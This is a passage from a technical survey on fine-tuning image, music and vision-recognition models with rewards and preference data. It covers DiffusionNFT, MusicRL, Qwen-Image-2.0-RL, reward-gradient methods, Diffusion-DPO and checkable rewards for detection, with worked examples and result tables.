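3. The method mixes each picture with new random noise, so the correct velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$ is known.
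4. Training moves the network's prediction towards that velocity for good pictures and away from it for bad ones.

The fourth step uses two combinations of the current prediction $v_\theta$ and the prediction $v_{\text{old}}$ of the network that made the pictures:

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

$$L = r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2$$

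Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the update and is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, $v^+$ is the current prediction and $v^-$ is its mirror image about the old prediction. Suppose the old prediction was 0 and the correct velocity for this picture is 1. For a weight of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 0.6. For a weight of 0.2, it is lowest at −0.6, so the network learns to move its prediction away from that picture. A picture of average quality, with a weight of 0.5, leaves the prediction at 0.

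*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning a generator only on its best pictures, which ignores the information in the bad ones. A KL penalty is simple to add, since the squared distance between the current velocity and the reference model's can serve as one. *DiffusionNFT* claims up to 25 times the efficiency of *Flow-GRPO*. That figure comes from the method's own developers, but some gain is plausible because the method learns from finished pictures and doesn't need to store or revisit the path to each one.

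Other methods dispense with reinforcement learning entirely and train on preference pairs or pass the reward's gradient back into the generator.

### Music made of tokens

The obstacle seems to come from how diffusion and flow models generate pictures, rather than from pictures being continuous where text is discrete. Music is no more like written language than a picture is. *MusicRL* (2024) fine-tuned MusicLM, which generates music from a text description. According to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), MusicLM is autoregressive, so it generates a piece one token after another. Each token has a probability, so the language method should carry over almost unchanged, without denoising steps or added noise.

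*MusicRL* fine-tuned three versions of MusicLM. The first used automatic rewards for sound quality and for matching the description, and listeners preferred it to MusicLM in 83% of the comparisons that had a winner. The second used a reward model trained on users' choices between pairs of clips, and listeners preferred it to MusicLM 74% of the time. The third combined both rewards and beat every alternative more than 62% of the time, so human feedback added something that the automatic rewards missed.

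*FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which cleans up noisy speech recordings, and *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which reads text aloud, both use flow models. Both had to replace the deterministic sampler with a random one, as *Flow-GRPO* did for images. Some image generators produce tokens instead. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes several that developers trained with GRPO, including SimpleAR and T2I-R1. The need to replace the sampler therefore depends on how the model generates its output, and the medium matters only because developers usually choose diffusion or flow models for images.

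The lack of exact probabilities in diffusion models may not fully explain why language came first. *MusicRL* appeared nine months after DDPO, even though *MusicRL*'s base model produced tokens. Exact probabilities made the method easier to transfer, but researchers still had to collect listeners' judgments, and a piece of music takes longer to judge than a picture.

### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL: a full production system

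Most of the research above tests one method with one or two rewards, often training only a small set of added parameters. A commercial generator has to do many things well at once. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team applied reinforcement learning to the whole of Qwen-Image-2.0, a flow model that generates and edits images.

The team used five rewards. Three scored pictures generated from text for matching the prompt, for aesthetic quality and, in pictures of people, for realistic and attractive faces, skin and hair. Two scored edited pictures for following the instruction and for keeping the person's face recognisable. Fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models provided every reward except the last, which came from a separate face-recognition scorer because the vision-language model missed small changes in a person's identity.

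The fine-tuned models answer with a score from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.1, a score of 4 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 4.2. This avoids the tied scores that Liu, He and colleagues got from a vision-language model's written answers.

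For the aesthetic reward, annotators scored individual pictures from 1 to 5 for quality and fidelity. The Qwen team also trained a second reward model on comparisons and used each model to train the generator. The reward learned from individual scores led to finer texture and fewer visible faults. This doesn't directly contradict Liu, Liu and colleagues' finding in favour of comparisons, because they measured how well a reward model predicted people's choices between videos, while the Qwen team looked at the pictures the generator produced after training. The Qwen evidence is also weaker because it consists of example pictures and the two kinds of annotation had different instructions. Annotators making comparisons were told to prioritise prompt match over appearance.

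The team first built the reward models, then trained one specialist to generate images and another to edit them, and finally combined the two specialists into a single model.

To train the specialists, the team computed advantages within groups, as GRPO does. Like Ban and colleagues, it rescaled the rewards before adding them, but its weights depended on the prompt. Faces counted for more in portraits, and matching the prompt counted for more in pictures containing text. The team also discarded prompts for which all the pictures in a group scored about the same, which partly addresses the weakness that Sun and colleagues identified.

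Xu and colleagues call their training GRPO-based but do not specify the loss. They generated the training pictures with a deterministic 40-step sampler, which would suit a loss like DiffusionNFT's better than *Flow-GRPO*'s. When they trained on all 40 steps, the pictures deteriorated within a few rounds. They got better results by training on only some of the steps, mostly early, noisy ones, where the overall layout takes shape.

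Another difficulty was classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step, the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The Qwen team tried three arrangements:

- With guidance both when generating the training pictures and when updating the network, training became unstable and the pictures eventually collapsed.
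- With no guidance at all, the reward rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost artistic styles and the ability to depict well-known people.
- With guidance only when generating the pictures, training stayed stable and kept those abilities.

Black and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. In their experiments with reward-weighted training, quality fell after the first round unless they also used guidance during the updates. The difference may come from the generator or the loss, and neither team tested the other's set-up.

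In the last stage, a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, generated pictures along its own path. At each point on the path, training moved the student's velocity towards the one the relevant specialist would have predicted there. This stage needed no reward model. The student also learned to reproduce the effect of guidance, so it no longer has to run twice per step. In the team's examples, its pictures looked better than those from a model trained on both tasks at once.

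The strongest evidence of improvement comes from blind public voting, in which the generator's Elo rating rose from 1,115 to 1,193 for making pictures and from 1,256 to 1,349 for editing them. At those ratings, the new version would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the old one for making pictures and 63% for editing.

The team also used Qwen-Image-Bench, where an automatic judge scores images out of 100. The judge was trained on more than 130,000 labels from 80 professional artists.

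| Qwen-Image-Bench category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | +2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | +1.57 |
| Match to the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | +1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | +4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | +6.72 |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | +2.61 |

The smallest gains were in aesthetics and prompt match, the two qualities the rewards targeted most directly. The categories may not measure exactly the same things as the rewards, so the small gains are not clear evidence that the rewards failed. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 remained well ahead, with an overall score of 64.69.

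People supplied much of the information in this system, but none of it during reinforcement learning, when automatic scorers judged every picture. The aesthetic reward and the benchmark's judge both came from human scores, while the face-identity reward measured similarity and did not require human opinions about quality. After training, people voted on the finished model. Xu and colleagues do not report how many human labels their rewards used, so readers cannot compare that number with the 5.6 million votes that Ban and colleagues used.

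## Training image models on preference pairs or through the reward's gradient

DDPO and the methods that followed it learn only from the reward model's score for each picture, so they have to generate many pictures to determine which changes raise the score. Three other approaches avoid reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted training is ordinary training in which higher-scoring pictures count for more. Reward-gradient methods work backwards from the score through the generator to calculate how each parameter affects the score. Diffusion-DPO trains directly on people's comparisons of pictures.

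### Weighting ordinary training by reward

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, February 2023), published three months before DDPO, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow simple prompts more closely. Each prompt specified a number, a colour, a background or a combination, such as "two green dogs in a city". The team generated 27,528 images from about 2,700 prompts, and two labellers marked them as good or bad matches or skipped them. They marked 70% of the images for colour prompts as good matches, but only 34% of those for counting prompts.

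The team trained a small network on CLIP's features to predict these labels. They also trained it to tell true prompts from false ones. For a picture that labellers had accepted as a red dog, a program wrote false alternatives such as "blue dog" and "green dog", and the network had to score the true prompt highest. This made the network more accurate, and on new prompts it picked the picture people preferred about 80% of the time.

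The generator then trained on the loss

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(x, c)\, \log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

where $r$ is the predicted label for picture $x$ and prompt $c$. The first term covers pictures that the generator had made before training began, and the second covers 625,000 real images, with $\beta$ setting their weight. The probability of a picture is as hard to calculate here as in reinforcement learning, so the usual denoising error takes its place. This is the squared difference between the noise added to a picture and the noise the network predicts. In effect, a picture with a reward of 0.9 counts 4.5 times as much as one with a reward of 0.2.

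Lee and colleagues had nine raters compare the tuned generator with the original on 120 prompts. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the tuned generator matched the prompt better. The original had a small lead on image quality, 15% to 10%. They also measured quality with FID, which compares generated images as a group with real ones, and for which a lower score is better.

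| Training data | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled pictures | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled pictures | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Both, plus real images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Adding real images to the training undid much of the damage without lowering the reward. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training had a similar effect. Some pictures were still oversaturated or repeated an object, and some were too similar to one another.

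Best-of-n sampling did almost as well. When the reward model chose the best four of 16 pictures from the original generator, a majority of at least seven raters preferred its choices for prompt match in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. The tuned generator beat these choices on prompt match by 20% to 10% but lost to them on quality by 3% to 20%. The reward model therefore seems to have contributed more than the training did, although best-of-n sampling requires generating the extra pictures every time.

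Xu and colleagues, who built ImageReward, later tested reward weighting on prompts from real users. People preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to those of the base Stable Diffusion 1.4 only 39.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which lie between 0 and 1, so training still pushes the generator towards bad pictures, though less strongly than towards good ones. The narrower prompts in the original experiment may have hidden this weakness.

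### Using the reward model's gradient

A reward model is a neural network, so backpropagation, the calculation used to train such networks, can find how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score. The calculation can then continue back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters, as long as small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the picture.

Image samplers meet this condition because, with the random noise held fixed, a slightly different parameter gives a slightly different picture. Sampled text does not change smoothly. Suppose a language model writes "cat" when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.600, and "dog" otherwise. Raising the threshold to 0.601 changes the word in only one case in a thousand. The score's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it cannot guide training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO use the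 gradient of the word's probability instead.

For an image sampler that turns the noisy picture $x_2$ into $x_1$ and then into the finished picture $x_0$, the gradient is

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \theta} + \cdots\right)$$

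Each term in the brackets gives the effect of the parameters at one denoising step. Terms for earlier steps contain more factors because the parameters' effect at those steps passes through every later step.

The first method of this kind was Xu and colleagues' reward feedback learning (ReFL). They found that ImageReward could distinguish good pictures from bad ones after about 30 of the 40 denoising steps. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished picture directly, and sends the gradient back through that prediction alone. It alternates this with ordinary training on captioned images to prevent overfitting. On real users' prompts, people preferred its pictures to those of the original generator 58.8% of the time.

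Two methods published in autumn 2023 can send the reward's gradient further back, through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion's sampler. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp.

Doing this naively takes a great deal of memory, because backpropagation needs the network's intermediate values from every step. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, ordinary training on one picture at a time uses about 20 gigabytes, so 50 steps would need about a terabyte. Both teams used the same two remedies:

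- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. AlignProp trains about 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million, which halves the memory to about 500 gigabytes.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only a few intermediate values, such as the input to each denoising step, and recalculates the others when backpropagation reaches them. This brings the total down to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics processor, but each update takes about twice as much computation.

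### How far back the gradient should go

Using the full gradient worked badly for both teams. Within two passes through the training data, AlignProp's generator produced the same picture whatever the prompt. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew very large as it passed through more steps. If each step enlarged it by 10%, for example, the first of 50 steps would contribute about 107 times as much as it would without that growth, and a few early steps could dominate the update.

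Truncating the gradient means dropping the terms for earlier steps. Clark and colleagues tried different cut-off points when training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS v2, a CLIP-based reward model.

| Steps the gradient passes through | Average HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |

Training on the last step alone works well even though the layout of a picture takes shape much earlier. The same network performs every step, so a change learned at the last step also affects the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by switching on the trained matrices for only part of the process. The pictures changed substantially only when the matrices were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

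A variant called DRaFT-LV scored slightly higher, at 0.354. It adds a little noise to the finished image twice, has the network remove it each time, and uses the extra gradients to reduce the variance of the update. DRaFT-LV takes about 10% more computation than the basic one-step version and learns about twice as fast.

Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about truncation. AlignProp picks a new random cut-off between 0 and 50 steps for each update. This gave an average reward of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed cut-off of 10 steps and 2.91 for one step. They argue that a short cut-off teaches the generator to adjust details but not content. Both teams used Stable Diffusion and HPS v2, but their generator versions and training settings differed, so it isn't clear why they disagree. They agree that training should not use the full gradient at every update.

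### Speed and its side effects

Gradient methods raise the reward quickly. DRaFT maximised a predicted aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. On four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPS v2 reward of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

In AlignProp's evaluation, which collected 500 responses per question, people also preferred its image quality to that of the base generator, which had no fine-tuning, 79.2% of the time. They preferred it to ReFL's 71.2% of the time and to DDPO's 82.4%. For prompt match, the figures were all between 63% and 66%. AlignProp's lead in quality was slightly larger over DDPO than over the base generator, so the DDPO run was probably a weak example of reinforcement learning. The comparison with the base generator is better evidence that AlignProp works.

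Faster training also leads to over-optimisation sooner. In DRaFT's aesthetic training, the pictures improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. Training on several reward models made Stable Diffusion much better at depicting "a raccoon washing dishes", but the model also produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Another test suggests that part of the measured gain was specific to the reward model used in training. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPS v2, the HPS v2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.347, but when they trained on PickScore, it rose only to 0.288. Their best remedy was to multiply the LoRA matrices by a number below one after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. This preserved more of the improvement on other reward models than a KL penalty or early stopping did.

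The reward also needs a usable gradient. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a person's preference has none, but a neural network trained to predict it does. A vision-language model's written verdict also lacks a usable gradient because it is sampled text. Developers can sometimes work around the problem. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in a differentiable form, and LaSRO trains a differentiable substitute for the reward.

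The gradient can also improve a single picture without training the generator. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several methods that use the gradient to adjust part of the generator's input, such as the starting noise. But the adjustment has to be repeated for each picture. When Clark and colleagues tried one of these methods with 20 rounds of adjustment, generation became about 60 times slower.

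### Diffusion-DPO: from probabilities to denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023. It adapts DPO to diffusion models, which can't readily supply the output probabilities in the DPO loss. The derivation, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, outline, replaces these probabilities in four steps:

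1. It replaces the probability of the picture with the probability of the whole denoising path, which is a product of simple Gaussian steps.
2. The dataset contains only finished pictures, so the true path is unknown. Training approximates it by adding fresh random noise to each picture.
3. The logarithm turns the product into a sum over all $T$ steps, and this sum equals $T$ times the average step. Training can therefore pick one step at random for each pair. Moving the average outside the logistic function gives an upper limit on the original loss, and training lowers that limit instead.
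4. At one Gaussian step, a prediction closer to the correct denoised picture has a higher probability. The logarithm of that probability falls in proportion to the squared error in the predicted noise.

Let $e_\theta$ be the policy's denoising error and $e_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, with $w$ for the preferred picture and $l$ for the rejected one. The loss is then

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\right]$$

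Suppose the policy's error on the preferred picture is 0.90 and the reference model's is 1.00. On the rejected picture, the errors are 1.05 and 1.00. The policy's error is therefore 0.10 lower than the reference model's on the preferred picture and 0.05 higher on the rejected one. With a scale $\beta T$ of 10, the value inside the logistic function is $-10 \times (-0.10 - 0.05) = 1.5$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first picture is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is 0.20. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

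The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in error. If the policy's errors were 1.05 on the preferred picture and 1.20 on the rejected one, the probability would again be 0.82, even though the policy had become worse at denoising both. The comparison with the reference model discourages extreme changes but does not prevent this.

Each pair needs four network evaluations because the policy and the reference model each process both images. Training does not require generating images or backpropagating through a chain of steps.

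### Flawed winners and constructed pairs

A comparison shows which picture is better but not whether that picture is good. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of app users' choices, in which the preferred picture has visible faults or unnatural colours. If both pictures in a pair have badly drawn hands, a model trained with Diffusion-DPO can learn to reproduce the less bad hands, but the pair gives it no example of well-drawn ones.

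Chen and colleagues therefore built pairs without asking people to compare pictures. They started with the more colourful professional photographs in HPDv3. One model located the most noticeable part of each photograph, and an old version of Stable Diffusion redrew that part, usually badly. They labelled the original as preferred and the altered copy as rejected, then kept the 512 pairs whose originals had the highest PickScore.

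Training first moved the generator towards the photographs in general, then applied Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. The table compares the results with Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality, and higher is better for every measure in the table.

| Generator and training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
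| with Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-judged pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| with two-stage training, 512 constructed pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| with Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-judged pairs | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| with two-stage training, 512 constructed pairs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Diffusion-DPO slightly improved the older generator on all three measures. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a PickScore gap of 0.38 means a person would choose the trained generator's picture about 59% of the time. On the newer generator, Diffusion-DPO raised the preference scores but lowered measured image quality. This fits the concern about flawed winners, because a stronger generator has less to learn from the older pictures in Pick-a-Pic.

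The 512 pairs did at least as well on these measures, but they don't show that photographs can replace the 851,000 human choices, because PickScore, which selected the photographs, was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. The two-stage training also contributed much of the gain. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the constructed pairs alone raised the PickScore only to 20.74, while the first stage alone raised it to 20.87. Chen and colleagues think the photographs were too different from the generator's own pictures for direct comparison to work well at first.

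The preferred pictures don't have to be real photographs either. Applying the same procedure to popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai raised PickScore to 21.57 and HPSv3 to 8.67, both higher than with photographs. Some of this may be because the scoring models tend to rate generated images higher. Still, the results are stronger evidence for choosing good examples and contrasting them with deliberately damaged copies than for using photographs in particular. In a small study with 18 participants, people also preferred the newer generator trained on photographs to the alternatives.

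### Keeping the noise that made the picture

Lu and colleagues address the second step of the Diffusion-DPO derivation, which approximates the generator's path from starting noise to picture by adding unrelated noise to the finished picture. A flow model's path is nearly straight, so this approximation trains the network at points that the generator did not pass through.

In the earlier flow-model example, the picture value was 0.8 and the noise value was −0.4. A quarter of the way towards the noise, the mixture was 0.5 and the velocity was −1.2. If training instead draws a new noise value of 1.0, the mixture becomes 0.85 and the velocity 0.2. Training then evaluates the network's prediction on a path that did not produce this picture.

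Prior noise-aware preference optimisation (PNAPO) stores each picture with the starting noise that produced it. Before training, the model generated two pictures for each of 20,000 prompts, and the one with the higher HPS v2.1 score was the winner. The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's but uses errors in predicted velocity instead of predicted noise. PNAPO also adjusts the strength of each update according to the difference in reward between the two pictures and the stage of training.

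Lu and colleagues report better preference scores on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with much less computation than Diffusion-DPO. However, existing datasets such as Pick-a-Pic usually lack the starting noise, so developers have to generate new images. When HPS v2.1 chooses the winners, the data also inherits that model's biases, and training depends on a reward model again.

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO uses rejected pictures only to update the generator, but they can also be useful during generation. Lu and colleagues describe Diffusion-NPO, which trains a separate model on undesirable examples so that classifier-free guidance can steer away from its predictions.

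### Data, computation and stability

The methods make different demands on developers:

| | Reward weighting | Reward gradient | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | Labels or comparisons to train a reward model | Labels or comparisons to train a reward model | Comparisons used directly |
| Reward model | Any score | Differentiable score | None |
| New pictures during training | None in Lee and colleagues' version | Needed for every update | None |
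| Main computing cost | Generating and scoring the pictures once | Sampling and backpropagation, with high memory use | Four network evaluations per pair |
| Main risk | Learning from poor pictures | Rapid collapse towards a few high-scoring pictures | Learning from flawed winners or unrealistic paths |

The direct evidence favours gradients over weighting. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people preferred ReFL's pictures to those from reward-weighted training 67% of the time. Prabhudesai and colleagues found a similar order when they trained on an aesthetic score and tested on new animals. The untrained generator averaged 5.64, reward weighting 6.04, DDPO 6.82 and AlignProp 8.71. These scores measure how well each method raises its training reward, and a higher reward does not always mean better pictures.

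Neither experiment compares Diffusion-DPO with gradient methods, because both came before it. The choice probably depends on the feedback available. A team with a reliable, differentiable reward model can use its gradients to improve the generator quickly, as long as people check the pictures often enough to catch a collapse. Diffusion-DPO suits a team that has a large archive of comparisons but no reward model it trusts. It avoids the risk of exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but the archive still has to contain pictures good enough for the current generator to learn from.

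## Vision models that recognise rather than generate

Many different pictures of two green dogs in a city could be good, so people judge an image generator by comparing its attempts. But a recognition task usually has a right answer. For example, a person can draw a box around each dog in a photograph, and developers can train a detector (a model that finds objects in photographs) to copy those boxes, so it isn't obvious what feedback on the model's own boxes would add.

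*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with training a model to imitate correct boxes. Its model, Rex-Omni, is a vision-language model that writes each box as four tokens, one per coordinate, on a scale from 0 to 999. The first problem is that the imitation loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If an edge lies at 33, the loss is the same whether the model puts the rest of the probability on 32, which is nearly right, or on 900. The second is that the model always sees the correct earlier boxes during training, and exactly as many as there are objects, so it never practises deciding when to stop. When it has to generate all the boxes itself, it misses some objects and draws others twice.

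### Using the task's own metric as the reward

Susano Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Computer Vision Models With Task Rewards*, added a second stage of training. After imitation, the model produced its own outputs, a program scored them against the annotations, and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, updated the model. The formula is the one for language models, except that it subtracts a baseline from the score:

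$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ is an output sampled from the model and $R$ is the score. The second sample, $y'$, supplies the baseline, which makes the update less noisy without changing its average. One of the detection rewards was the number of objects found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Suppose that $y$ finds five objects and $y'$ finds four but draws one of them twice. The scores are 5 and 3.7, so training makes $y$ more likely, with a weight of 1.3.

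Most of the scores rely on intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, offset sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120 in total, so their IoU is 0.67.

| Task | Measure | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Mean average precision (mAP) | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Object detection | Average recall | 54.4 | 68.4 |
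| Panoptic segmentation | Panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Colourisation | Share of vivid pixels | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Colourisation | Variety of hues | 1.03 | 1.84 |

Mean average precision measures how many objects the model finds and how many of its boxes are correct, taking into account its confidence in each box. The 15-point gain looks large partly because the starting model was deliberately plain. Pix2seq, a similar detector of the same size, scored 47.1 after its developers altered the training data to encourage more boxes. Reward training improved on that score by only about 7 points.

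Panoptic segmentation assigns every pixel to a category and, where relevant, to a particular object. The reward was the total IoU of the regions that matched an annotation, minus 0.3 for each region that matched none. The tuned model slightly outscored a version of the original model that used much larger images (45.8).

The two detection rewards used the same annotations, so comparing them shows how much the choice of metric matters. Training for recall alone lowered mAP to 16.8, because the model produced many poor boxes to miss fewer objects.

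Colourisation, which adds colour to a grey photograph, has no single right answer. Susano Pinto and colleagues wrote a reward for it by hand. When they rewarded saturation, the model produced garish pictures, so they stopped rewarding saturation beyond a threshold. They also had to reward variety, since the model otherwise used one dominant colour for the whole picture. The final scores show that the pictures became more colourful, but the evidence that they look better consists only of examples. It would have been useful to have people compare the pictures.

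The method takes its optimisation stage from language models but does not ask people to compare outputs. The model first learns from the annotations as demonstrations, and then a fixed formula, used in place of a reward model, scores its outputs against them. Susano Pinto and colleagues also saw no need for a KL penalty. People still contributed by drawing the annotations and choosing the metric.

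An experiment with image captions helps to explain why the second stage works. It scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches several human-written ones. A set of more than 100 captions from the imitation-trained model usually included a very good one, but the most probable of 10,000 scored much worse than a caption from the tuned model. The imitation-trained model could therefore already write good captions but did not reliably give them the highest probability. Reward training raised the average score from 120.0 to 134.5. It also led the model to end some captions with fragments such as "with a", which can match a few more words in the human-written captions but would displease a human reader.

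### Checkable rewards for vision-language models

Interest in this approach grew after January 2025, when DeepSeek reported that rule-based rewards had produced large gains in reasoning in its language model DeepSeek-R1. The survey *From Structure to Synergy* (2026) describes vision-language models that followed, including R1-V for counting, Seg-Zero for segmentation and VLM-R1 for detection. Most use GRPO.

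In *Visual-RFT++*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend a method introduced in *Visual-RFT* (2025). They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on very few examples and compared checkable rewards with imitation.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming flowers, pets, aircraft and cars, one example per class (accuracy) | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
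| Detecting eight kinds of object, four examples per class (mAP) | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| Locating an object from an indirect description, 239 training images (IoU × 100) | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |

With one example per class, imitation made the model worse, probably because copying one answer repeatedly encourages memorisation, whereas reinforcement learning gives the model many different attempts at the same image. Reinforcement learning's lead over imitation on the third test was about half as large for a model with 7 billion parameters. The evidence is strongest for cases where data is scarce.

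In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when the test was unlike the training data. They trained a model on plain descriptions of objects and their positions, then tested it on descriptions that required reasoning, such as recognising which player is the goalkeeper. Accuracy was 56.5% before training, and it fell to 54.8% after training by imitation but rose to 63.1% after training with rewards.

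Researchers disagree about whether the model should reason in writing before it answers. Liu, Sun and colleagues credit such reasoning with part of their gains. Yu, Lin and colleagues got better results without it in *Perception-R1* (2025). They point out that locating or counting objects is mostly a single step, which leaves little to reason about. They also found that training with rewards beat imitation by a larger margin on harder tasks such as detection.

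Rex-Omni shows what the reward adds when labelled data is plentiful. Jiang and colleagues trained it by imitation on 22 million examples, then used GRPO on 66,000 of them. The second stage took 8 GPU-days, compared with about 512 for the first. They measured the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false boxes, on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. After GRPO, the score rose from 68.2 to 72.0 when a match required an IoU of 0.5, but only from 15.8 to 15.9 when it required 0.95. Precision also rose much more than recall. So the main benefit was fewer duplicate and mistaken boxes, although Jiang and colleagues had also hoped for more exact ones.

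Checkable rewards can still be badly designed. Shen and colleagues first used mAP itself as the reward. Their prompts listed some objects that were in the picture and some that were not, but COCO's official scoring program ignores categories absent from a picture. False boxes for absent objects were therefore not penalised, and the model learned to report everything on the list. Its mAP on the full test, where those boxes did count, fell from 14.2 to 11.8. Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by the ratio of true boxes to predicted boxes whenever the model drew too many. If it drew 12 boxes for three objects, it received a quarter of the reward. With this change, mAP reached 21.1, compared with 18.5 for imitation.

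The opposite fault is also possible. The IoU part of the *Visual-RFT++* reward is the average over the boxes the model draws. In a picture of four mugs, drawing one box with an IoU of 0.9 would earn 0.9, while finding all four with an average of 0.8 would earn only 0.8. Rex-Omni's reward avoids this by combining precision and recall:

$$R = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}, \qquad P = \frac{\sum_j \text{IoU}_j}{m}, \qquad Q = \frac{\sum_j \text{IoU}_j}{n}$$

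where $m$ is the number of boxes drawn and $n$ the number of real objects. The single mug now earns 0.36 and the set of four earns 0.8.

Developers have also written rewards for other kinds of answer. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) passes the model's boxes and points to a separate segmentation model, SAM 2, and rewards the overlap between the resulting mask and the correct one. *HumanPhys* (2026) uses its benchmark's scoring rules as the reward, giving partial credit for nearly correct angles and quantities.

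A correct final answer is weaker evidence when a question requires both seeing and reasoning, because a model can misread a diagram and still guess the right option. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer trained reasoning more effectively than perception. Adding a reward for perception helped, even when another model estimated that reward, as long as the estimates were accurate enough.

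### Descriptions that mention things that aren't there

A description of a picture is still text, so the language method applies with little change, but raters have to check the words against the picture.

Hallucination, in which the model describes something that isn't in the picture, is the fault that has attracted the most attention. A simple way to measure it is to check the objects a description names against a list of what is in the picture. If a description names eight objects and two are absent, the error rate is 25%. A model can lower this rate by saying very little, so a fair test also has to count the real objects it mentions.

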